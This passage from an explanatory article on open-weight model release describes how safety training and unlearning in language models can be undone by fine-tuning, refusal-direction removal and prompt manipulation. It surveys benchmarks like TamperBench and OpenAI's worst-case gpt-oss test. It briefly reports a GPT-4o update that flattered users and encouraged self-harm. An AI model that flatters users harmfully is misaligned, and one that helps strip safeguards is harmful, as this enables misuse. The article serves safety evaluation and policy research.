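| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak change to the activations | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong change to the activations | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it before treatment, but less toxic after any of the treatments. When 4chan data made up more than 10% of the training data, the benefit from changing the activations began to shrink.

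To explain this, Li and colleagues define how entangled a concept i is with the others a model represents. If v_i is the direction of length 1 that stands for the concept in the model's activations, its entanglement is

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|,

the largest overlap with any other concept. A model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so some overlap is unavoidable. In a tiny artificial model, concepts that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and the overlap fell as they became more common. If toxicity overlaps heavily with, say, informal speech, then suppressing one also disturbs the other. A model that has seen plenty of toxic text can represent toxicity more separately, and simple probes did detect it slightly better in the model with the most 4chan text.

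This advantage can become a risk in an open-weight model, because an attacker who removes the treatment gets back a model that is more toxic than one trained on clean data. Strong changes to the activations also harmed general text prediction more in the model trained with 4chan text than in the one trained on clean data. The study covers only toxicity in small models, so it doesn't justify adding instructions for making weapons to the training data.

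A model that has never read about a pathogen may fail to recognise that a request about it is dangerous. Filtering dangerous subjects too thoroughly could therefore make the model's refusals less reliable, especially if the user supplies the missing facts. One possible compromise is to keep text that explains which things are dangerous and why, but remove the technical details. O'Brien and colleagues did not test how well their filtered models recognise hazardous requests, since they did not train the models as chat assistants.

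### Subjects that are hard to separate

Even for technical knowledge, filtering depends on separating dangerous material from useful material. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering and less well on niche topics within them. A developer who wants lasting protection may therefore have to remove not just a few dangerous papers but much of virology, including material that vaccine researchers need.

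Computer security is an even harder case, because attacking a program and repairing it both start with finding a flaw. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without weakening defence.

Results also depend on how developers build the filter. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found the data filtering for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss ineffective. They add that developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used to filter it, which makes such failures hard to learn from.

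Filtering may also become less effective as models improve. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. They may also work out some of the missing facts from general science that no developer would want to remove. If so, a filter that kept a 6.9-billion-parameter model ignorant could leave a much larger one with a good part of the hazardous knowledge, and developers would have to test the filter's effect again for each new generation of models.

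## Testing a model for what can be revived

Developers usually test a model in the form in which they release it. This can reveal harmful behavior, but it can't rule out that someone could make the model behave harmfully. For example, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. After a simple manipulation that involved no training, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

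Let s be a model's score on a test of some harmful behaviour, T the set of interventions that the testers try on a model M, and I the set of all interventions open to an attacker. If T is part of I, then, apart from random error in the scores,

max over a in T of s(a(M)) ≤ max over a in I of s(a(M)).

Testing the model as shipped means that T contains only "change nothing". Trying more interventions can raise the left side but never lower it, so any test gives a lower bound on what an attacker could get. Testers can't try everything in I. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are vastly more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. Many published figures come from a very small T. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* covers 27 models, but each test was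 a single question with no follow-up or second attempt, so the article treats every figure as a lower bound.

Auditors can better estimate which suppressed behaviors can be revived in a model by attacking their own copy and measuring which ones return. Che and colleagues compare this to designing a building for several times its normal load.

### What tampering finds that prompts miss

Che and colleagues used eight methods to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 unlearn hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added the released TAR model, which made 65 in all. They then ran 11 attacks on every version. Five attacks changed only the prompt, two changed the model's activations and four changed its weights.

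To compare the methods before any attack, they computed an unlearning score for each version,

score = ([W(M) − W(M′)] − [U(M) − U(M′)]) / [W(M) − W(random)],

where M is the original model, M′ is the unlearned one, W is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and U is a weighted average of three tests of general ability. A score of 1 means that the model is reduced to guessing about hazardous biology and has lost nothing else. With circuit-breaking, for example, W fell by 0.44 and U by 0.01, so the score was 0.43/0.45, or about 0.96.

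The table shows the best version's accuracy on the WMDP questions for each of six of the methods. Random guessing would score 25%, and the original model scored 70%.

| Method | Unlearning score | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit-breaking | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
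| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

After circuit-breaking, the best of five prompt attacks recovered two percentage points, while tampering recovered 40. An auditor who tried only prompts would have concluded that circuit-breaking had worked almost perfectly.

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, yet they recovered more than 30 points from every method that had left the model useful. A single step recovered over 25 points for six of the eight methods. Some attacks trained on biology papers, which could have taught the model a few facts, but one step on a few dozen passages could hardly have taught it the answers to a quarter of a broad test. TAR resisted the attacks best, but its model could barely write fluent answers.

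Companies that keep their weights private have a different reason to tamper with their own models. They want to know how the models will respond to prompts that nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues used their five prompt attacks as stand-ins for such prompts. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. They then tried a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that only the team members affiliated with the institute had seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

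Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what new prompts could recover, though the five exceptions show that it isn't a guaranteed upper bound. The 65 models are also far from 65 independent tests, since all derive from one Llama model and most differ only in how long they trained with the same method. The estimate can be much too cautious, as with the circuit-broken model, where it was about 66% while the known prompts reached only 28%.

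Milder tampering was better at predicting which models were weak against prompts. Models that recovered more after harmless fine-tuning, or after the researchers deleted some of their weights, also tended to recover more under prompt attacks, including the institute's. The researchers also predicted each model's worst result under prompt attacks from its results under four other attacks. Including some tampering attacks among the four modestly raised the correlation between predicted and actual results, from 0.77 to 0.83. In a parallel experiment on refusals, fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but with only nine models the researchers could not establish a reliable correlation.

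### The safety gap

An attacker needs a model that both knows the answer and is willing to give it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore multiply two measurements. One is accuracy a on the WMDP questions, which are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The other is compliance c, the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The toolkit, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures both before and after removing the safeguards, and the safety gap is

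gap = a_after · c_after − a_before · c_before.

As an invented example, suppose a released model has an accuracy of 0.70 and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its usable dangerous capability is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. After someone removes the safeguards, accuracy falls to 0.68 and compliance rises to 95%, so usable dangerous capability becomes 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646, more than 18 times as high. The safety gap is the difference between the two values, about 0.61.

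Under this formula, a model that knows nothing but guesses on every question appears to have a capability of 0.25. Rescaling accuracy as (a − 0.25)/0.75 fixes this and lowers the gap in the example to about 0.51. A small gap can mean that the safeguards withstood the attack, that the model has no dangerous knowledge, or that it had no effective safeguards to begin with. Anyone deciding whether to release a model should therefore look at its score after the attack as well as the gap.

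Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed safeguards by fine-tuning and by deleting the direction in the weights that controls refusal. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the altered models complied with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the safeguards had suppressed compliance without removing the underlying knowledge.

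The gap grew with model size in both families. In the Llama models, accuracy on hazardous biology rose from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion. If both models complied 95% of the time after losing their safeguards, their capabilities (accuracy times compliance rate) would be about 0.52 and 0.81, or 0.38 and 0.76 after correcting for guessing. By the corrected measure, the larger model would be twice as dangerous. Tests with the safeguards in place showed almost none of this capability, because the product stayed below 0.05 for every Llama model except the one with 70 billion parameters, which complied more often even with its safeguards.

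The Llama models came from three different releases, so they differed in more than size. For the largest one, the researchers lacked the hardware to delete the refusal direction and could only fine-tune a compressed version. The product also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as the harmless ones in WMDP. If the model does worse on the dangerous ones, the product overstates the danger. Fine-tuning typically lowered scores on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, a loss that the multiple-choice questions didn't reveal. Deleting the refusal direction left the trivia scores about the same.

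### Comparing models under the same attacks

Results from different laboratories are hard to compare because each laboratory chooses its own attacks, training settings and measures of harm. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) standardises all three. For each model and attack, its software tries 40 versions of the attack and keeps the one that produces the most harmful answers, provided the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, falls by no more than a tenth. Another model rates harmfulness from 0 to 1 according to whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is.

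When the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for maximum harmfulness without the limit on lost ability, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. A model like that may comply with every request but still be little help with a difficult attack.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with added defences, including TAR and circuit-breaking. All 21 reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack while keeping most of their ability. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Jailbreak-tuning, a form of harmful fine-tuning, was the most effective attack on 14 models, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning came close, averaging 0.81 to 0.82 compared with 0.84 for jailbreak-tuning. In early results, two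 larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were at least as vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning.

TAR lowered the worst result for Llama from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack, partly because the model stopped following the required answer format. The researchers also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

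Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful and training was short. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, harmfulness in the Qwen model reached 0.07, compared with 0.56 without the defence. Booster could therefore protect someone whose training data accidentally contain a few harmful examples. Against the full-strength attack, no version of the two defences the researchers tuned kept harmfulness below 0.82.

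The ranking is based on refusals and doesn't show whether the harmful answers were correct. Hossain and colleagues also did not test models protected by data filtering. Casper and colleagues add that current toolkits cover only part of what an attacker could do. Researchers have not adversarially tested tamper-resistant models against some other changes, such as merging two models or training a new model on the outputs of an old one. The highest score in such a benchmark is therefore a lower bound, though a much better one than a test of the released model gives.

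### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who is an expert in training models, has good data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but lacks the means to build such a model from scratch.

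They first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, for compliance, which brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises. The first stage is a clear case of revival, while the second both elicits existing abilities and teaches new ones.

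The biology version improved a great deal on some tests. On open-ended questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the biology version scored higher than human experts, who got about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and being able to use the browser.

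Hacking ability hardly changed. The released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it had already been trained extensively to use tools. Its score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error. No model in the comparison could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

The researchers compared the trained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests, but did worse on the other three and on all the hacking tests. In outside tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

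The trained gpt-oss model was generally the best of the open-weight models at biology. But Wallace and colleagues had not given the others the same training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already get. On most tests, another open model did as well or nearly as well as the released version of gpt-oss without its browser.

These results addressed the two release questions in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025): whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even strong fine-tuning had not brought the model to that level. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

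The test is a much better basis for that decision than a refusal rate, but OpenAI was judging its own product against its own threshold. The researchers also say they may have fallen short of the worst case, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They suspect that more biology training wouldn't bring quick gains, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had seen about twice as much biology data. This evidence is indirect, and it may only show that the filtering was too mild to matter.

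Few developers seem to have followed the example. In 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model reported to have undergone adversarial fine-tuning before release. Dombrowski and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta did not publish the methods or results of its tests for weapons risks, and that DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its models.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This drop measures how much ability the filtering removed. To learn how much of it an attacker could restore, someone would have to fine-tune the filtered model and test it again. Later releases may include such a test.

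### The government evaluation of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. They published the results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) call the assessment preliminary and say they could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. They report no fine-tuning.

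One test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 24%. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, which the leading models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

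The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

A single completed attack proves that the model can attack a small, badly defended network by itself, at least in a simulation without active defenders. The evaluators also found that its safeguards didn't block any of its attempts, so anyone with the weights would have at least this much ability without first removing its refusals.

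The failures are harder to interpret. If we treat the 41 tasks as a random sample, 0 successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. That margin accounts for chance, but not for what the model might do after training on similar tasks or with better tools. Extra training barely improved hacking in the gpt-oss study, which gives some reason to expect little from it here, but gpt-oss was a weaker model from a year earlier. The evaluation therefore supports the claim that Kimi K3 performed well below the leading models under these conditions, but it doesn't establish how far below them a determined attacker's version would be.

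Kimi K3's successor soon made the ranking out of date. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot may have added much of this ability when training K3.1 Pro, so the result doesn't prove that it was already latent in Kimi K3.

### When revival fails

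If testers try to revive an ability and fail, the ability may be absent or the attempt may have been too weak. Suppose they think beforehand that the model has the hidden ability with probability π, and that their method would reveal a hidden ability with probability r. If the method never gives a false alarm, the probability that the ability is there despite the failure is

P(hidden | failure) = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)].

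If π = 0.5, a failure with a very good method (r = 0.9) lowers the probability to 9%, but a failure with r = 0.3 lowers it only to 41%. The result depends heavily on r, which testers rarely know. They can estimate r on password-locked models, but the estimate will be too high if natural suppression is harder to undo than a password lock.

Trying more methods helps less when the methods tend to fail together, as real ones do. Three independent methods with r = 0.3 would all miss a hidden ability 34% of the time, and if all three failed, the probability that the ability exists would drop to 26%. But when Che and colleagues analysed how their 11 attacks performed across the 65 models, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. Eleven failures of related attacks are therefore much weaker evidence than eleven independent failures, and an auditor would gain more from one very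 different attack than from several variants of the same one.

The reason an attempt failed also matters. If an attack failed because its training was unstable, as some of the attacks on TAR did, the failure is weak evidence about the model. The hacking version of gpt-oss often failed because it misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early. Better software around the model could correct some of these faults without adding any knowledge of hacking. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to elicit more hacking ability, including demonstrations from a stronger model, and none added more than four percentage points. This makes a large hidden hacking ability less likely, though all these attempts used fairly simple tools.

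A failed test also shows only that the model did not succeed in the number of attempts it was given. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of those exercises at least once. An attacker using a private computer to search public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably could not.

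## What revival implies for releasing model weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, every user can modify their own copy after the developer's last change. The model's behaviour at release then matters less than what users can turn it into, what resources that takes, and whether the developer can do anything about it afterwards.

### From download to misuse

Besides switching off filters and tampering with the model, someone with the weights can connect it to a search engine or a private library. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may then be able to look it up. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and suspect that the same holds for language models. They knew of no direct test in large models, so it is unclear how much an ignorant model with a search engine would lag behind a knowledgeable one.

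An attacker needs more data and skill to add missing knowledge to a model than to remove its refusals. A few training examples or a direct edit to the weights can remove refusals, but adding knowledge requires someone to find expert material, judge it and prepare it for training.

The computation is usually cheap. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues used one graphics card and less than $200 to reduce the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to about 1%. Even if a safeguard withstands thousands of training steps, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, Casper and colleagues estimate. That estimate is probably too low for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At one byte per parameter, its weights would fill 20 chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each, and fine-tuning the model would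 take more. Few people have such a machine at home, but a company or a criminal group could rent one.

High costs also protect less than they seem to, because only one person has to pay for the tampering. If it costs F to strip a model of its safeguards, N people share the result, and each pays r to run it, the average cost per person is

F/N + r.

An attack that costs $50,000 works out to $50 per user if a thousand people use the result. A developer therefore needs to ask whether anyone willing to share the result could afford the attack, not just whether a typical criminal could.

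After the release, the developer has few options left.

| What the developer can do | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for misuse | Yes, for all customers | Only through reports from others |
| Cut off a user | Yes | No |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Only the official download, not existing copies |
| Repair a fault | Yes, for everyone at once | Only in a new version, which attackers can ignore |

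In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

Licences don't help much either. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Websites that distribute models can delete stripped copies but have trouble finding them all. A developer can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but Casper and colleagues note that ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, merging or compression can make current marks undetectable. On a site such as Hugging Face, it would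 take millions of comparisons to work out from the weights which models descend from which. These methods may still help investigators trace a misused model.

### What different attackers have to supply

Attackers differ in how much work they have to do themselves, and a safeguard that stops one of them may be irrelevant to another.

| What the attacker does | What the attacker supplies | What can stand in the way |
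|---|---|---|
| Downloads a stripped copy | Hardware, or an account with someone who hosts the copy | Missing knowledge, removal of copies, checks by hosting companies |
| Strips the model | A few examples or an edit to the weights, and some skill | Missing knowledge, tamper resistance if it holds |
| Teaches the model what it lacks | Expert data, more skill and more computation | Data filtering, controls on sensitive data |

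Anyone who can run a model can use a copy whose safeguards someone else has stripped. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards are in circulation. In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of technology, tested two ready-made stripped models. They complied with 89% and 100% of its requests for help with terrorism.

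Tamper resistance protects against these people only if it stops everyone who might make a copy for them. It may stop a curious amateur from modifying a model, but the amateur can use a modified copy once someone more skilled publishes one. Casper and colleagues report that the best resistance independent testers have confirmed lasts only several hundred training steps. Resistance at that level mainly keeps well-meaning users from damaging a model by accident.

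Data filtering is more likely to hold up after release, but sharing can undo it too. If an expert teaches a filtered model virology and publishes the new weights, everyone else only has to download them. Far fewer people could do this than could remove refusals, and an expert with harmful plans has reasons not to attract attention by publishing. Still, a developer who relies on filtering should watch for copies that have been retaught the missing knowledge, as well as copies with refusals removed.

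Very large models are also hard for people to run themselves, but someone else could host them. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects a black market in access to open models that are close to the frontier, like those in malware and stolen passwords. This is a forecast, though the incentives for such a market are easy to see. If one emerged, companies that rent out computing power would be important for stopping misuse, since they could check who is running a stripped model for large numbers of customers.

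### Documented misuse and feared misuse

The clearest documented harm from modified open models is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it. They also cite researchers who found text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. The thousands of models with disabled safeguards are evidence that many people want such models, but not of how they use them. Some users probably just dislike refusals, and others study the models.

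By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which terrorists used AI as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 different tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The figures cover AI tools of all kinds, so they don't show how many attacks depended on an open model stripped of its safeguards. They also don't show whether an attack would have failed without the tool.

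People fear that a terrorist group will run a stripped frontier model on its own hardware, where no company can see the conversations or close the account. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argued in 2026 that generative AI will make terrorists more efficient but is unlikely to transform what they do. They note that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible and simple. A group with that preference will probably use a small, weaker stripped model for now, because a model with trillions of parameters doesn't fit that description unless someone hosts it.

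Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against taking this as evidence of safety. The warning is reasonable because the models of 2025 were much weaker than today's, and the absence of catastrophes with weak models is little evidence that strong ones are safe. But it is still some evidence about how many people have both the intention and the resources, apart from a model, to cause a catastrophe.

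### Judging a release by its worst cheap version

If anyone can modify a model after release, it makes sense to judge the release as if the developer were publishing the most harmful version that people can cheaply make from it. Let h be a model's usable dangerous capability, as in the safety gap, and let a stand for any change to the model M, including added tools. For a budget B, the number that matters is

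R(M, B) = max of h(a(M)) over all changes a that cost at most B.

The released model's refusal rate has little effect on R. A model that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing have nearly the same R if a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning makes the first behave like the second.

The principle is useful only with a sensible budget B, because with no limit on B it would count against publishing any weights. A developer could set B at a few hundred dollars for common crimes such as fraud, since few fraudsters will spend more on modifying a model. For biological weapons, where a single success could be disastrous, B should be much larger, such as the million dollars in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. Because people share stripped copies, B should be the amount available to the most capable person who is likely to share one.

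R(M, B) can also rise for an unchanged model as methods improve and computing gets cheaper. The developer should almost certainly leave a margin for later attacks, though its size is mostly guesswork.

R measures only how dangerous the model could be in the wrong hands. Basing the whole decision on it would treat every user as an attacker, when nearly all of them want help with code or homework. A developer also has to estimate how many people would misuse the model, how much the release adds to what they can already do, and what everybody else gains. But those estimates should start from the version that an attacker would use.

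### What is already public

The most common argument for releasing a capable model is that attackers already have something as good. For a set of models that are already public, the marginal risk is roughly

ΔR = R(M, B) − max of R(M′, B) over all public models M′,

with a negative result counting as zero. If a stripped version of an older model can do everything that a stripped version of the new one can, withholding the new one protects very little.

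Both terms of the formula need the same treatment, but developers rarely give it. The comparison by Wallace and colleagues makes the new model look riskier because only gpt-oss had extra training. Comparing a new model with its safeguards on to an old one with its safeguards off would instead make the release look safer than it is. The second term, the baseline, also has to be reliable. For hacking, the UK's AISI tests leading open models on narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and on simulated attacks against whole networks. To provide that baseline, such tests would also have to cover modified versions of those models.

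Judging each release only by its marginal risk can also miss a gradual rise in total risk. If every developer may release a model that scores up to two points above the best public model on some test of dangerous ability, ten releases in a row can raise the best score by 20 points, though no single increase looks important. A fixed limit on R, in addition to the comparison, would stop this.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how the company assessed its Inkling models, which were not among the most capable. The company mainly asked whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models, and it held that a model could do so without advancing the frontier of dangerous capability. This caution is reasonable because a new model might match an older one's score but run on one chip instead of 20, or be easier to fine-tune. Either would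 give more people the same ability.

A model being considered for release should normally be compared with other open models. A closed model may be more capable, but its owner can monitor it and shut out attackers, so its abilities are harder to misuse. Closed models do give some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* calls it a blessing that open models reproduce a capability 6 to 18 months after closed laboratories have it. It also notes that people thought open-weight models were extremely dangerous in 2019 and again in 2023, and that the fear passed both times.

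Past false alarms are a reason to ask for measurements instead of predictions, but they are weak evidence about models that can complete a network attack on their own. The delay may also have shortened. In UK AISI's tests of simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was only about four months older. And a delay helps only if defenders use it. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reports that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) believes nobody can restrict AI's offensive hacking abilities to well-meaning users any longer. The alliance is urging organisations to prepare for attacks.

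### Barriers outside the model

A model supplies information and sometimes actions, but many harms take more than that. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill. As a simple illustration, suppose that an attacker succeeds only if they have the right knowledge (probability k), get the materials (m) and carry out the work correctly (e), and that these are independent. Then

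P(success) = k · m · e.

If a model raises k from 0.2 to 0.8 and m · e is 0.01, the chance of success goes from 0.2% to 0.8%. The other barriers limit the increase to 0.6 percentage points, but the risk still quadruples. If the harm could kill a great many people, that may be reason enough not to release the weights. The barriers may also not be independent, since a good model can explain how to carry out the work and help when something goes wrong.

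Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on biological misuse, one from the US National Academies and one from the RAND Corporation. The National Academies dealt mainly with specialised biological design tools. RAND dealt mainly with general language models and was much more worried. Both found that the systems of the time could not create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this finding needs regular checking. It also suggests putting safeguards outside the models. Özcan and colleagues want tighter controls on sensitive databases, laboratory equipment and the materials for biological and chemical weapons. These controls work against attackers no matter which model they use or how they have changed it.

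This objection is weaker for hacking, because working attack code is already most of what an attacker needs. The attacker still has to reach the target and avoid detection, but faces no step comparable to laboratory work in biology. A developer may therefore reasonably tolerate a higher R for biology questions that mainly test book knowledge than for tests in which the model itself breaks into a system.

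### What defenders gain from open weights

Open weights also greatly benefit safety research. Most of the experiments on revival used Llama, Qwen or other models that researchers could download, and many would have been impossible through a chat window. For example, researchers have to read a model's activations to discover that it still recognises harmful requests after it has stopped refusing them. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a release that let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier.

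Organisations can also realign a downloaded model for their own use, and keep it running even if the developer loses interest or changes its terms. Defenders can use the same hacking ability as attackers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their software, including neglected old systems. Saxe adds that restrictions on the best closed models have kept many defenders from using them, although the companies that host those models have staff watching for misuse around the clock. If attackers can use a strong open model and defenders can't use a stronger closed one, the restrictions may do more harm than good.

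Some of these benefits don't require unrestricted downloads. A company could let vetted researchers fine-tune a hosted model and read its activations, and let security teams use it on their own code. That would preserve much of the research value without giving attackers a copy. But the company would then choose who gets access and which questions they may study, and it has little reason to favour its critics. Whether open weights are worth the risk therefore depends partly on how good hosted access is, and for many outside researchers it has not been very good.

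How much defenders gain also depends on the type of danger. A hospital or a small software company can use a hacking model to find and repair flaws in its own systems. Detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous has no comparable everyday use, and the vaccine researchers who need it are few enough to vet. The case for releasing weights is therefore much stronger for general coding ability than for specialist knowledge of biological weapons.

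### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 is a useful test of these ideas because the company measured its safeguard's effect. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields.

Moonshot had noticed that hacking ability rose steadily as this training grew. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the rise to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security data from both mid-training and reinforcement learning and kept ordinary programming tasks.

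It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing with the program's usual protections on. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Constantin gives Moonshot's figures for two other open models, 33.3% for Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

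Filtering doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the new training would otherwise have added to K3's score, about a sixth. More attempts could make up the difference. If every task were equally hard and the attempts independent, a success rate of 81% in three attempts would mean about 42.5% in one, so four attempts would solve 89% of the tasks and five would solve 94%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and some may remain unsolved however often the model tries, so an attacker would probably need more attempts than this. Even so, the filter seems to increase the number of attempts an attacker needs rather than prevent the attacker from succeeding.

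The filtering probably achieved so little for two reasons. Finding and exploiting flaws draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The filtering also came late. K3.1 Pro started from K3, which had already solved a third of the tasks, so removing data from the later stages could not take away what K3 had already learned.

This also makes it uncertain whether the ability behind the missing 9.5 points is absent or latent. If K3's earlier training included the relevant knowledge, fine-tuning on a few security tasks might bring it out. If the model needs thousands of such tasks to catch up, the filter has forced the attacker to supply knowledge the model lacks. Moonshot has the unfiltered version for comparison, so it could fine-tune the released version on increasing numbers of tasks and publish how many it takes to reach 90.5%. Maier, Constantin and AsiaOne report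 scores only for the two versions as trained, not after further fine-tuning. The 81% is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could get from the weights.

The model's refusals hardly affect that bound, since Struppek and colleagues bypassed them without any training. Of the two safeguards, only the filtering requires an attacker to do more than remove a refusal.

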